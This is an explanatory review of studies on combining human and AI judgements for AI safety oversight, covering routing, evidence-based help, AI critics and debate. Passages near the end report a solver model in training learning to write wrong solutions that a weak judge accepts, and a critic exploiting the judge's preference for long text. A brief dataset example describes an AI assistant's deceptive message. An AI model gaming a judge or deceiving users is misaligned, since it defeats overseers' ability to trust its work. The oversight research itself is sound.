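Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much there is to gain from combining human and AI judgements. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, the task was to judge whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others were factual questions or puzzles. Three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash judged the same items. The table compares the human answers with Sonnet's.

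| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because using the human answer on those items would correct the model. The 15.5% is the risk, because using the human answer there would replace a right answer with a wrong one. An ideal chooser, which picks the right answer whenever the human or the model has it, would score 78.0% (65.3% + 12.7%). Its gain over the more accurate of the two always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 12.7 points.

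If people's errors were independent of Sonnet's, the opportunity would be 21.7% (62.5% of 34.7%). It is lower because people and Sonnet share many errors. Sonnet and Gemini share more, as the earlier results on correlated errors would suggest. The correlation was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between people and a model. People were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they were more useful as a second checker because they corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets.

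In the robot tasks, some of the opportunity comes from people and Sonnet making different mistakes. On the simpler tasks, people rightly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet rightly refused only two that people accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused one that people accepted. Part of the difference is that people refuse more readily, so a developer might get some of the same benefit by telling Sonnet to be stricter.

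### When help makes people repeat the model's errors

Shi and colleagues also tested two ways for a model to help people judge. In the first, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short argument for each. Raters saw the answers in random order and did not see which one Sonnet favoured. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then combined the answers into a final one for the rater to review.

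| Help | Human accuracy on all items | On items the model got wrong | On items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suggested answers (Sonnet)** | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| **Smaller questions (Gemini)** | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Raters who had Gemini's help were more accurate overall but less useful as a check on Gemini. They were right where Gemini was wrong on about 8% of items, compared with 13.2% for raters without help. Even someone who always picked the correct answer when the rater and Gemini disagreed would therefore have scored about 71% with helped raters, compared with 76.6% with unhelped ones.

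One conversation shows how a model's misreading can mislead human raters. An AI assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then told the user that it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included that reading, but also the argument that the last message was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw them chose "not deceptive". When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong and another was right, raters who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time in this dataset.

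Splitting up a task can also lead people to wrong answers when the model has the right one. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a particular Danish singer and 60 years after a particular Danish producer. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but it showed each rater only smaller questions with some of the answers filled in. The three raters each started from a different filled-in fact and ended with a different wrong director. On another dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers, so raters mostly reviewed its work instead of adding their own.

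These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the changes. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Each kind of help came from a different model, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The helpers had no web search, whereas the models they were compared with did on two datasets. On one of these, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with suggested answers. The difference in search access can't explain every decline, because accuracy also fell on detailed unsafe robot plans, where the instructions prohibited outside help. People's accuracy there fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions.

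An earlier experiment with similar methods had better results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave people the two answers GPT-5-mini rated most likely, on items where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, where they were wrong. People gained mostly by adopting right answers, which the model could have supplied without them. Splitting tasks into smaller questions helped with reading comprehension but not with spotting deception, perhaps because the questions were about the conversation's topic rather than whether the AI was acting deceptively.

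### Choosing between human and AI answers

A program can also collect a human and an AI answer separately and choose between them, which researchers call routing or hybridisation. This keeps the AI's answer from influencing the person, but the program has to choose without knowing which answer is right. It gets more items right than always using the AI would only if the human answers it picks correct the AI more often than they replace a right AI answer with a wrong one.

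Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between human and model answers across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Some rules used the answer from whichever side was more confident, and others used the human answer when the model's confidence was low. Even when the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better side alone.

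The main obstacle is that confidence is a weak sign of who is right. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time and Gemini 68%. Human raters agreed more strongly on the right one 64% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule that relied on consistency missed 39 human corrections. One rule fitted to Gemini's results always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 corrections people could have made.

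For some tasks, other signs may work better than confidence. In one dataset, people and Sonnet judged whether each of four statements about a culture was true, and usually exactly one was. When Sonnet marked several as true, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 96 questions, while the reverse happened on 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, it was right and people were wrong on 133 questions, while the reverse happened on 20. Using the human answer only when Sonnet marked several would therefore have gotten 73 more questions right than using Sonnet alone, a gain of about six percentage points. But this pattern was found by looking at the answers, so a rule based on it might fail on new questions.

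Routing has worked on a single, well-defined task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI with web search judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of about five people was right 80.6% of the time. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human answers for these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 right answers.

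The gain on new sentences might be a little smaller, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% limit partly for its good results on these ones. This kind of routing also can't correct errors the AI makes with high confidence. Of the roughly 236 sentences the AI got wrong, only about 111 were among the 280 that went to people. Even if people had rated all 280 correctly, the other 125 errors would have remained, and overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

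Routing helped much less on varied tasks in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. A firm considering routing should therefore test it on its own kind of work and weigh the cost of the human answers against the gain, which in this experiment was one more right answer in every 250 items.

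### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help for people judging the sentences the AI was unsure about. Each kind showed raters one or more of search results, quotations from web pages, and the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. Unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Search results with quotations raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second rise could be due to chance.

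Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but lowered it significantly below the unaided level when the verdict was wrong. Only the quotations with search results helped when the AI was right without doing detectable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that quotations can be accurate and relevant even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, and readers who never see that conclusion have to draw their own.

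This differs from the help in Shi and colleagues' study, which gave people the model's opinions but no new outside information. It also fits the earlier finding that links to sources improved people's discernment more than explanations did. But a quotation can mislead if the AI has left out a better source that contradicts it. Jain and colleagues warned their raters that the evidence might be insufficient or irrelevant.

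Evidence, combined with routing and majority votes, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided raters. This may overstate the benefit, because the unaided ratings came from an earlier round and some raters had practised since then. By a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them. The version that added reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score now made them significantly worse. The best kind of help therefore depends on the checker's skill, which can change within a few rounds of practice.

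Another approach is to show arguments for and against several answers. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave 300 people one of two kinds of AI help and asked them to decide which German law an illegal social media post broke. Another 150 people worked without help. The table shows how often the helped groups chose the right law.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
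|---|---|---|
| **One suggested law with a reason** | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| **Arguments for and against several laws** | 82.0% | 74.0% |

In the second version, the AI still made stronger arguments for the wrong law when it was wrong, but people resisted them more often. The loss of 4.7 points when the AI was right could be due to chance. If both differences are real, the arguments give higher accuracy overall whenever the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. Below that rate, the single suggestion does better unless mistakes on the harder cases are especially serious. People also took longer with the arguments, a median of about 236 seconds compared with 204.

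Noticing that the AI is wrong may not change a person's decision. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the output of a panel of AI judges that rates teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they revised their own ratings about as often after seeing an error (21%) as after seeing a correct output (17%). A study that counts only how often people disagree with the AI would miss this.

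### AI critics

An AI critic points out possible errors in an output and leaves the decision to someone else. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example for computer code, OpenAI's CriticGPT. For its training, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

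The inserted bugs made the critiques easier to judge, because contractors could see whether each critique mentioned a known bug. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

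CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. When contractors edited its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so the person mainly reduced false alarms while the AI found most of the bugs. This is useful in code review, where false alarms waste time, but it gives little protection against bugs the AI misses.

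People can also review the critique instead of the original work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this with mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. A small model answered 46.1% correctly. People who reviewed its answers reached 53.1%, and people who reviewed its critiques of those answers reached 56.3%. The idea is that a specific objection is easier to judge than a whole solution, but people can't judge an objection that the critic never raises.

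### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Irving and others proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so honest answers would tend to win.

Two 2024 experiments on debate reached different results, apparently because they gave the judges different information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises both. Khan and others tested questions about a story that only the debaters could read, and debate helped because the debaters could quote the relevant passages to the judge. Kenton and others found smaller benefits on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Some of the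 benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from the quoted evidence rather than from the debaters arguing against each other.

More recent experiments tested whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates between two copies of GPT-4o. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer.

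However, the single adviser is a weak comparison because it had to argue for the wrong answer about half of the time. From the paper's counts, people ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for the falsehood. If those rates held, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to higher accuracy than debate did. Debate is most useful when people have no good reason to expect their adviser to be right.

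*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while a single adviser brought no improvement. But there were only two possible answers, so guessing would have given about 50%, and more than half of the rise only brought the debate group up to that level. Combining several people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, whereas letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

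When other AI models judged the same debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Discussion among several copies of one model also tended to spread mistakes. Copies in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, while the reverse happened in panels of different models.

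Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps an AI judge check code and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it rather than defend an assigned side. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the critic helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. The judge approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them.

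A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a developer could skip the longer debate. The conditions for success are plausible but not established, because they are based on only five pairings.

### Training models with a critic

A critic can also make it harder for a model in training to exploit a weak judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a less capable model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gained by convincing the judge that a solution was wrong.

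Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards. The gain from adding a critic was small, but accuracy with a critic also did not decline after its peak, which is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

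The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though a short critique may leave out an explanation that the judge needs. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

### Help that people can check

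The most useful help in these experiments gave checkers something they could verify without trusting the helper's judgement. A quotation can be compared with the web page it came from. If a critic names an input on which a program fails, the checker can run the program on that input. If the critic is wrong, the checker loses some time but doesn't have to accept a false conclusion. An argument for an answer is harder to check, because the checker may have to solve the whole problem to find a flaw.

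The timing of advice may also matter. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's own judgement before showing any advice, as in the older experiment on answering first. Keeping that judgement would preserve corrections that people might abandon after seeing the AI's answer. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to help people who already have access to the answers of an AI that is usually right. None of these studies tested combining answering first with showing evidence but no verdict.

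Such a test should include errors in answers the AI is confident about, since routing by confidence never sends these to people. The accuracy ratings shown to physicians in the trial described earlier have a similar weakness. Having people check a random sample of the confident answers would let a company estimate how many errors it misses when routing by confidence.

A company could also withhold the AI's help on a random tenth of the items that people check. When it later learns the right answers to some of these items and the others, it could compare people's accuracy with and without help, separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong. If people correct more of the AI's errors without help, the company should change the help, even if the help raises overall accuracy. The company would need to repeat the comparison as checkers gain experience, because Jain and colleagues'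 raters stopped benefiting from help that had been useful at first.
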